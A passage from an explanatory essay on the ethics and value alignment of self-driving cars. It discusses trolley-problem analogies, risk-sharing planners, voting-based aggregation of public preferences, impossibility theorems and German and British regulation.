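This doesn't quite fit Foot's essay. The explanation she came to prefer rests on the duty not to injure people, and a car that hits a pedestrian injures someone whether or not the car has intentions. The people who write its software do have intentions. Roff cites the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argues that programmers bear more responsibility for a bad outcome than a driver would, because they have time to get it right.

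A more serious difference is that the trolley problem leaves out fault. Nyholm recalls that when philosophy teachers present it, a student often asks whether the person who pushes the man off the bridge would go to jail, and the teacher usually tells the student to set that aside. After a real crash, people ask about responsibility immediately. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in 2016, the company admitted partial responsibility. Tesla denied all responsibility when a man died that year in a car on Autopilot.

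Fault may also affect who should bear the danger. The workmen on Foot's two tracks are equally innocent, but in traffic one person has often caused the emergency. Nyholm cites Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who think a reckless driver may have a weaker claim to be protected from harm than somebody who took every precaution. The Moral Machine treated crossing illegally as just another characteristic, like age or fitness.

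Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on grounds of responsibility that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid somebody in its path unless it can do so without endangering others. Lawlor thinks this holds even if one should divert the trolley in the trolley problem. Chris Gerdes, an automotive engineer at Stanford, reached a similar view about a cyclist who runs a red light. He asked why a car should avoid the cyclist by swerving into another car that was obeying the law.

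Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) presents Gerdes as justifying a decision to plough into the cyclist, but in the words it quotes, he only questions passing the harm to a third party. The article also makes the good point that a protected cycle lane would keep the car and the cyclist apart.

Some critics think it is wrong even to discuss such dilemmas. Nyholm describes a lecture by the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whether a lifeboat should go to five people or to one. She thought the only proper question was why there weren't more lifeboats. John Harris objects to basing life-and-death policy on people's gut reactions to cartoons. He thinks it should come from slow legal and moral deliberation. The Moral Machine's creators take nearly the opposite view. They think that if people reject how the cars behave,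 they won't use them, and lives that the cars could have saved will be lost.

Allison's reply is useful to a transport department, which can build the cycle lane, but less useful to an engineer whose car will be on the existing road next month.

In 2016, Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that the philosophical literature on trolleys mostly doesn't deal with the right subjects, because it contains little about risk or legal responsibility. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White disagree. They think Foot's and Thomson's early papers help to distinguish people already involved in an emergency from those who are not. Lawlor's rule depends on a distinction of this kind.

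Nyholm concludes that comparing crashes to trolley problems should be one method among several. He argues that even if the comparison fails, working out why shows what matters in real crashes. That is true, but it is a weak defense, because the same could be said of almost any bad analogy.

### A thought experiment is not a test

The comparison does more harm when people use it to grade a machine. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to treating dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset with a way of measuring performance on it. Researchers compare image classifiers, for example, by the percentage of a standard set of photographs they label correctly. When the Moral Machine is the benchmark, the data are its visitors' choices, and a car's software scores well if it chooses as they did on average.

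LaCroix calls it a category mistake to use the trolley problem as a source of correct answers. Philosophers use it to find out what makes two similar cases feel different. They change one detail at a time until people's reactions change, then look for an explanation. That explanation has the form "if your intuitions are these, then this is why you have them," which doesn't establish which action is right.

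The survey data are a proxy for what is morally right. Closely matching the data only shows that the software agrees with the people surveyed, but a company might advertise this as ethical driving.

LaCroix considers the reply that, if there are no moral facts, what people find acceptable may be the best available standard, and the survey measures that. LaCroix accepts this but says it misses the point, because researchers often present their results as measuring ethics when they have measured opinion.

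However, the claim that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer seems too strong. Foot thought it clear that the tram driver should steer towards the one man, and she needed that judgement to test her explanations. Such a case can be useful as evidence even if it is not useful for testing the person or system that answers it.

### Keeling's defence

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) grants, for the sake of argument, that no car will ever face a trolley case. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still describes many real gases well. Keeling thinks an idealised dilemma can similarly isolate one property of an action, such as whether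 it kills somebody or lets them die, and show whether that property matters.

Keeling applies this to a claim by Julian De Freitas and colleagues that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill several people. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the motorcycle away from the crowd. A car designed only to minimize total harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter.

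Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) has a similar case. A car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. Software that always maximised safety would hit the one with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair, and it would penalise riders for protecting themselves.

Both cases can be used to test an objective before anyone builds the car. "Minimise total harm" sounds reasonable, but in each case the behaviour that scores best on it is one that many people would reject. The researchers who trained the Lego arm, by contrast, discovered their mistake only when the arm flipped the block.

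Keeling also has an answer to the point about uncertainty. Under the usual theory of choice, a car compares actions by their expected value:

expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …

Sensors and prediction software supply the probabilities. Trolley cases are about the values, which the car needs whether or not the outcomes are certain. In the example of the woman at the kerb, the designers could not have worked out from any amount of information about her that hard braking should carry a 10-point penalty.

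Some philosophers have used trolley cases to design algorithms that take a description of a crash and return the permitted action. Keeling agrees with critics of trolley cases that these algorithms don't suit real cars, which may not know how many people are involved and usually run on neural networks instead of explicit rules. So he and the critics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. He wants trolley cases to inform the people who design the objective, and most of the objections are to putting the cases, or answers to them, into the car.

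The comparison with physics has a weakness. Scientists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, and they know the error grows at high pressure. Nobody has a similar way to check how well a principle from an idealised dilemma applies to an ordinary left turn. Keeling puts the burden on his critics to explain why it wouldn't apply. That seems fair for a motorcyclist in a skid, but less obviously so for a risk of one in ten million.

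### Small risks over millions of trips

Such tiny risks can still add up to something like a trolley problem. A car that passes a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave, and giving the cyclist more may leave less for someone else. The chance of a crash on any one trip is tiny, but over millions of trips the choice affects how many cyclists and how many passengers get hurt. Writers on self-driving cars call this the statistical trolley problem.

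The bull bar in the title of *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) is a familiar example of such a shift. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that can protect the vehicle in a collision but make the impact worse for a pedestrian. Nobody who fits one is choosing a victim, but if enough drivers fit them, more pedestrians will be badly hurt.

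Suppose a self-driving car is passing a cyclist while a lorry drives alongside in the next lane. The car can stay in the middle of its lane or move towards the lorry. In this invented example, one unit of expected harm is one serious injury per 100 million such passes.

| Position (invented figures) | Cyclist's expected harm | Passenger's expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 40 | 5 | 45 |
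| Moved over | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Moving over cuts the total risk by a third but doubles the passenger's risk. If a fleet of these cars makes 100 million such passes, 20 fewer cyclists and five more passengers will be seriously injured. Nobody can predict who the five will be, and nobody could identify them afterwards, because some passengers would have been hurt anyway.

This makes the trade easier to accept than pushing a man off a bridge. The same person may be a passenger one day and a cyclist the next, and somebody who does both equally often is better off if the cars move over, though somebody who never cycles is worse off. It could still be reasonable to ask that person to accept the extra risk, since the cyclist remains in twice as much danger and the car causes most of that danger. But this is an argument about fairness, which the total of 30 doesn't settle.

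A designer who only asked whether the cyclist or the passenger should bear the risk would miss a third option, which is for the car to wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. Suppose waiting took ten seconds and removed nearly all the risk. Over 100 million passes, the delay would total about 278,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, or $185,000 for each of the 30 serious injuries avoided, which many people would consider a bargain.

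People don't seem to want cars simply to minimise the chance of a crash. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute risk. In every country, the vast majority departed from that principle. The answers were very similar across cultures, whereas the Moral Machine found clear differences between groups of countries. The two studies used different questions, so the newer result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that people may agree more about everyday risks than about who should die.

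A European Commission expert group also treats dilemmas as an extreme case of sharing out risk. According to *What should AI see?* (2022), the group thought acceptable behaviour in a dilemma could "organically emerge" from good principles for ordinary driving.

### A planner that shares out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes such trades explicitly. It generates many possible paths for the next few moments and calculates a risk for every road user on each path. It then picks the path with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step, and starts again.

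The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends on speed, mass, and the angle and place of impact. Mass matters because the lighter party's velocity changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms together with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 94 per cent of the difference in speed and the car's by about 6 per cent. The software deliberately ignores age and sex.

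A limit on acceptable risk comes first. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and the car can stay behind instead, it stays behind. Among the paths that pass, the software adds up costs for risk, delay and discomfort. The risk cost combines four principles:

- Keep the average risk low.
- Keep the differences between people's risks small.
- Keep the worst possible harm low, however unlikely it is.
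- Give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger.

The designers have to set a weight for each principle, and the cyclist example shows how much can depend on these weights. We can add a third position, right beside the lorry, where the cyclist and the passenger each have an expected harm of 18. To keep the arithmetic short, we use only the first two principles, with equal weights.

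| Position (invented figures) | Average harm | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 22.5 | 35 | 57.5 |
| Moved over | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Beside the lorry | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The car drives beside the lorry, because that makes the two risks equal. Compared with the position before it, this lowers the cyclist's risk by 2 units and raises the passenger's by 8. If the software also counts the lorry driver, whose risk is close to zero in every position, the three costs become 41.7, 23.3 and 24, and the car chooses the second position instead. Counting the lorry driver therefore changes the risks to the cyclist and the passenger, even though the lorry driver's own risk hasn't changed. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to public debate and further research. Asking the public about the principles may not be enough, however, because few people who support equal treatment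 would expect this result.

The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk.

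The results for simulated accidents were less clear. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The ethical planner is built to reduce calculated risk, so a reduction in that risk is only modest evidence that the planner protects people. The researchers did not test the principle about responsibility because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

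Responsibility would be hard to judge anyway. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and the car can't tell which. A more recent planner, in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), can switch which road users' risk it minimises. Its designers could compare the results before deciding how much weight to give each road user's risk.

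### What companies say, and how often their cars crash

Companies have mostly tried to avoid the subject. Nyholm reports that people in the industry call such dilemmas very unlikely and complain that discussing them stifles innovation. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the braking calculation suggests they are largely right about the likelihood.

At the Paris motor show in 2016, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. He argued partly from uncertainty, saying that the car should save the life it can be sure of saving. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many buyers would want such a car. But the statement caused a public outcry, and von Hugo withdrew it, saying that journalists had taken it out of context.

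Asked in 2025 whether society would accept a death caused by a robot, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that it would, and that the company expects a fatal crash and plans for it. Streetsblog USA understood the plan to involve taking cars out of service for retesting. From this, the public can learn what Waymo would do after a death, but not how its cars distribute risk beforehand.

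The review *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's published data suggest its cars have far fewer crashes involving injury or property damage than human drivers do. It also finds that self-driving cars still fail mainly by misperceiving or misclassifying what is around them. If so, better perception is likely to prevent more injuries than better answers to moral dilemmas.

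Comparing a self-driving fleet with human drivers requires care because the fleet may drive on easier roads or in better weather than the average person. Many people also never report minor scrapes, so the human figure for property damage is partly a guess. Injury crashes are a better comparison, and they are common enough to give useful numbers for a large fleet.

Deaths are much rarer. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on American roads, or one death per 75 million miles. By the formula used earlier for simulated episodes, a fleet would have to drive about 225 million miles without a death before we could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was lower. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive more than 350 million miles.

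Even a very low crash rate would not show who bears the remaining risk. In the cyclist example, total injuries fall by a third while injuries to passengers double. A company that published only the total could truthfully report a large improvement. A regulator would need separate rates for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, preferably on similar roads, to detect the shift in risk.

### What an answer would leave out

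Even if everybody agreed on what a car should do in every trolley case, and engineers added the answers to its software as a perfect set of rules, the software would still have to determine how much room to leave a cyclist, when to slow down for somebody at the kerb, how many needless stops to accept for each real danger, and how long to wait behind a delivery van. These choices would come up on nearly every trip, and the agreed answers would settle few of them.

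The rules also would not have prevented the failures in Tempe and San Francisco or the illegal passes in Austin, and they would not correct a reward function under which a crash every 110 metres is acceptable. Trolley cases can expose a bad principle, as Keeling's motorcyclist does, so they are worth a little of a design team's time. But a team that treated the dilemma as the whole ethical problem would be using an incomplete proxy for good driving. It would carefully specify the car's behaviour for an event that might never happen and leave the rest of the objective to whoever was tuning the weights.

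## Who should decide which values a driving system follows?

The people at Chalmers who chose the robot's score knew what they wanted from it, and nobody else had much of a stake in whether it flapped its wings. A driving system affects a passenger who wants to arrive, a cyclist who wants room, a manufacturer that wants to sell cars and a state that wants drivers to obey its traffic laws. Its engineers may therefore find no single answer to what people want.

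### Six things a car could align with

The philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six possible targets for an AI system. One driving decision shows how much they differ. A passenger who is late for a train says, "Get me to the station as fast as you can." The car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road and can either squeeze past or wait for a wider stretch.

| Target | What the car follows | What it does behind the cyclist |
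|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the passenger says | Squeezes past, because that is faster |
| Expressed intentions | What the passenger means | Waits, if the passenger meant "as fast as you safely can" |
| Revealed preferences | What the passenger's behaviour shows | Squeezes past, if the passenger does so when driving |
| Informed preferences | What the passenger would want if rational and well informed | Waits, if passing would only get the car to a red light sooner |
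| Interests | What is objectively good for the passenger | Depends on what missing the train would cost and how risky passing is for the passenger |
| Values | What the car morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | Waits, if those standards forbid endangering somebody to save a few seconds |

A car that follows instructions literally has the same problem as King Midas's wish, which gave him what he asked for instead of what he meant. A car that understands intentions avoids this problem, but its passenger may really intend it to squeeze past other road users.

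Behaviour is hard to interpret, because many different reward functions can explain the same actions. A driver who passes cyclists closely may not care about them, or may be bad at judging gaps. Gabriel also points out that people adapt their preferences to what they have come to expect. Cyclists who are used to close passes may keep riding without complaint, and a car that learned from their behaviour might treat such passes as acceptable to them.

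Better information would correct the passenger's mistakes, but a passenger who knew the exact risk to the cyclist could still care more about catching the train. Serving the passenger's interests doesn't solve this either, because it leaves out the cyclist's. If the car counts both people's interests, it needs a rule for weighing them against each other.

Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, partly because they can include the other targets. Under such principles, the passenger could choose the destination and ask the car to hurry, within limits that protect everyone else. But somebody has to set those limits, and people disagree about what they should be.

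### Fair ways to choose

Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles despite moral disagreement, because he doesn't think the solution is to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. The leading theories all have implications that most people find hard to accept, or leave too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's beliefs on the rest. Gabriel discusses three fair ways to choose.

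One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are the best-known candidate. A right to life plainly forbids running over a cyclist so that a passenger can catch a train, but it doesn't determine whether the car should leave the cyclist one metre of room or two.

Another approach is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. In the earlier example, a car was passing a cyclist with a lorry alongside. Moving over gave expected harms of 20 for the cyclist and 10 for the passenger, while driving right beside the lorry gave 18 for each. Someone equally likely to be either person who wanted the lowest expected harm would have the car move over, because the average is 15 instead of 18. Someone who wanted to protect whoever came off worst would have it drive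 beside the lorry. The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't settle which of these choices is fairer.

The remaining approach is to combine people's views, either by calculation or by voting and debate. Researchers have built a version of this for cars.

### Letting the public vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Their program describes each outcome of a crash by 23 numbers, such as how many women, doctors or dogs would die and whether they are crossing legally. It learns a weight for each number from a voter's answers. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's score for that voter. The predicted chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

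Φ(score of x − score of z)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 84 per cent. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

It then averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In an emergency, a car would use the average weights to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score. This takes almost no time, whereas consulting a million separate models would take far too long. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under their averaged model. The outcome with the highest score is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never makes a winner lose because it gained support.

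Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much the averaging loses by comparing its choices with a vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes to choose from, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. But this doesn't show that the individual models describe the voters well. The average visitor had made about 14 choices, which is very few for learning 23 weights. The researchers acknowledge this, and mention a project on distributing donated food in which many of the voters answered as many as 100 questions. The models in that project predicted about 90 per cent of the voters' choices.

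A more basic objection is that public opinion may be prejudiced, in which case an accurate summary of it would be too. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that bias in the answers would be built into cars. Noothigattu and colleagues had written that their system could arguably make "credible" decisions, but the 2019 paper argues that a credible decision is not necessarily ethical.

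The system would even strengthen some prejudices. If the average weights slightly favoured executives over homeless people, the car would save the executive whenever two outcomes differed in no other way, even though nearly half the voters might have chosen differently. The homeless person's family could reasonably expect a better justification than a survey result.

The weights measure whom people were willing to spare on a website, not how much happiness each death would destroy, so they do not show that the system maximises utility. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should count at all. They intended the vote only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law did not settle what to do. They also hoped to add ethical and legal principles that would take priority over the vote.

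Averaging also gives minorities less influence than their share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a population of two groups, each with its own set of weights. By their formula, a 30 per cent minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all choices gets its way in about 26 per cent of the disputes. If the groups disagree on five choices in six, the figure falls to about 13 per cent. The more the two sets of weights oppose each other, the more they cancel out, leaving an average that mostly reflects the majority.

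People might also exaggerate their preferences. The majority can always report weights that exactly offset the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing its answers alone, the majority wins every dispute. Real populations don't divide so neatly into a majority and a minority, and visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate because no car was going to use their answers. They would have a reason if carmakers adopted the system.

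A lottery would avoid both problems. The car would pick one voter at random and do what that voter preferred, so a 30 per cent minority would win 30 per cent of disputes and nobody would gain by lying. But few people would want to share a road with a car that might act on the preferences of an extremely prejudiced voter.

Voting may work better for ordinary traffic than for choosing victims. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, simulated a traffic light where two one-way roads cross. When they trained it only to minimise the number of stops, it never changed, so cars on one road flowed freely while those on the other waited forever. Training it only to minimise waiting made it switch constantly and caused many stops.

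They then let the approaching drivers vote every five seconds on which of the two aims mattered more. This produced a reasonable balance between stops and waiting. At four of the six traffic levels tested, weighting the aims in proportion to the votes worked better than following only the majority's choice. In light traffic, a fixed formula that combined the two aims did better still, so voting is not the only way to repair such an objective. The designers had chosen the two aims and limited the vote to drivers, so a pedestrian waiting to cross would have had no say.

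### When no ranking satisfies everybody

Averaging scores always produces a ranking, which majority voting may fail to do. Take the earlier choice between waiting behind a delivery van, going round it and squeezing past, and imagine three equally large groups of voters:

- Passengers want to save time, so they prefer squeezing past, then going round, then waiting.
- Oncoming drivers want their lane kept clear, so they prefer waiting, then squeezing past, then going round.
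- Van drivers want to keep their mirrors and get on with their work, so they prefer going round, then waiting, then squeezing past.

Of the three groups, two prefer squeezing past to going round, two prefer going round to waiting, and two prefer waiting to squeezing past. So whichever option the car takes, a majority would prefer a different one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based only on people's rankings can avoid all such difficulties. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks AI systems might work around Arrow's theorem, for instance by comparing how strongly people feel. He is more worried by results from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He argues that these comparisons may have no satisfactory trade-off to calculate.

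One of these results, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows, with invented numbers for how good each life is:

1. A thousand people have excellent lives, worth 100 each.
2. Their lives improve to 101, and a million other people come into existence with lives barely worth living, worth 1 each. This seems no worse than the first population.
3. Everybody has a life worth 2. This is much more equal and has a higher total, so it seems at least as good as the second population.
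4. Everybody has a life worth 3, which is clearly better than the third population.

The fourth population must therefore be better than the first. Yet many people think a thousand excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives that are barely worth living. An objective that gives each population a score has to reject at least one of these judgements, because the fourth population can't score both higher than the first and no higher than it. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people would not help, because their choices would contain the same contradiction.

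Eckersley says that engineers find trolley problems for cars somewhat absurd, and that his argument applies more directly to systems such as those that allocate medical care. He expects similar conflicts between almost any competing aims, but the theorems he uses don't prove that for driving, because a car behind a van doesn't decide how many people will exist. Engineers can write a consistent objective for that car, but many people will dislike what it does.

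Eckersley's remedy is to make the objective uncertain. The system could use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unordered. He proves that escaping a circle requires leaving at least two comparisons open, because if only one is open, the remaining judgements form a chain that settles it. The system could instead give each judgement a probability. In a circle of n judgements, at least one must then have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. That is a quarter for the four populations and a third for the three majority preferences about the van.

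Partial rankings are practical, since rulebooks for self-driving cars already let designers leave the order between two rules open. But the car still has to do something when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests that a system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. A car behind a van can safely wait for a while. Waiting would be a sensible default, but it is the oncoming drivers' first choice and the passengers' last, so somebody still has to justify it.

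### What German and British law say

Governments have begun to address this question, though philosophers still disagree. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth forbids distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, when a crash is unavoidable. This rules out acting on the preference for saving the young, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine survey. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under it, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

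These last two provisions are in tension. They are easier to reconcile if the programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash, because then it doesn't choose a particular person to sacrifice.

An old person is more likely than a young one to die in the same collision, so a car that follows the rule on personal features and ignores age may not always minimise deaths. Germany accepts this so that people's protection does not depend on their age.

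In 2021, Germany wrote much of this into its Road Traffic Act for cars that drive themselves in approved areas. Their software must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the software must put human life above everything else. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

The same law also covers a far more common case, in which a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must put itself in a safe state and can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. A car stuck behind the delivery van at a solid centre line would stop and request approval to cross the line. The legislature has put the traffic rules above the passenger's time and given a person the power to make exceptions.

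Britain chose a standard of driving instead of rules about victims. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. They must first consult organisations representing the industry, road users and the cause of road safety.

British courts already apply a very similar standard. A driver commits the offence of careless driving by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. This gives engineers some guidance about the passenger who is late for a train, because a careful driver would not squeeze past a cyclist. The Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 miles per hour. The standard is less helpful where careful drivers differ, or where a machine makes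 mistakes no careful driver would make. The principles would also need to address how cars distribute risk, which an overall safety figure can hide.

The Act became law in May 2024 but left most of the details to later regulations. In June 2025, the government began collecting evidence for the safety principles and announced that it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless services from spring 2026. It opened a wider call for evidence that December. It planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

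### Aligned with whom?

The two laws protect people who never bought the car. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes such people central to its definition of alignment. The idea comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of a car owner and a mechanic. The owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may profit from unnecessary ones, and the owner can't tell which are which.

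LaCroix argues that things can go wrong in three ways when an AI system acts as an agent on behalf of a principal. The objective may be a poor proxy for what the principal wants. The principal may not know enough about the system to predict or check what it does. And different principals may want different things. LaCroix separates "shareholders", who build, sell, regulate or use the system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects.

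All three apply to a car overtaking a cyclist. Its reward may set too low a penalty for a close pass. The buyer can't find out in the showroom how much room the car will leave, and a regulator may be unable to establish afterwards why it left so little. The car may also suit its passenger but frighten the cyclist. LaCroix would therefore ask whether the car is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to get there, rather than just whether it is aligned.

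Asking how to choose values fairly is better than asking whether a car shares "human values", but a fair procedure is not enough. Passengers and cyclists could agree on how much room a car should leave, and engineers could still write a reward that fails to produce that behavior, or a company could conceal the failure.

The account fits less well where the software makes a mistake, as Uber's did in Tempe. Describing the mistake as a gap in the engineers' knowledge of their system doesn't help anyone repair the classifier. LaCroix also claims that, for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. That may be true of good driving as a whole, but a regulator can measure how much room cars leave and how often they injure cyclists, and can act on the results without a complete definition of good driving.

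LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance by institutions that set objectives, inspect systems and let affected people challenge decisions. Britain's Act provides for some of this, including inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Institutions still need a way to decide how much risk to allow.

### How much misalignment is acceptable?

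van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the view that full alignment is impossible. People can't all take part in choosing the values, the values may conflict or change, and engineers can't encode them completely. Even a system that is very closely aligned may do something unacceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground. Some children will fall, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft.

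Van Lier and colleagues argue that the risk remaining after all reasonable precautions is acceptable only if it is limited, justified, and open to later reassessment. Whether a risk is limited depends on how likely, severe, and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether small risks add up. Whether it is justified depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and whether those people can get protection or compensation. They stress that acceptance by a majority doesn't settle whether a risk is justified, which is also the main objection to programming cars according to survey results.

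They wrote the account for robots that keep learning new skills after they leave the factory, and they mention self-driving cars only briefly. Parts of it apply easily to cars. They would introduce a robot first in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where staff can supervise it, and only later in private homes. A carmaker could similarly start with a supervised fleet in one district before selling cars to the public. But a museum can identify nearly everyone its robot will affect and ask them what they want. A carmaker would struggle to do the same, because anybody can use a street, including people who have never heard of the trial.

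A self-driving car can limit the risk to a cyclist by keeping its distance, slowing down before passing and staying off roads where its sensors work poorly. Justifying the risk is harder, because the passenger saves time while the cyclist carries much of the danger without having agreed to it. Compensation after a crash helps, but it doesn't amount to consent. Van Lier and colleagues would have a group of experts and stakeholders judge whether a system suits a particular setting, but they leave open who would oversee the process. Cyclists would also have good reason to ask how well the group represents them.

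Being able to revise the assessment matters especially for cars, because a company can change a whole fleet's software in a few weeks. Waymo introduced and repaired its school-bus fault through software releases, so a regulator who had approved the fleet's behaviour in July 2025 would have needed to reassess it in August.
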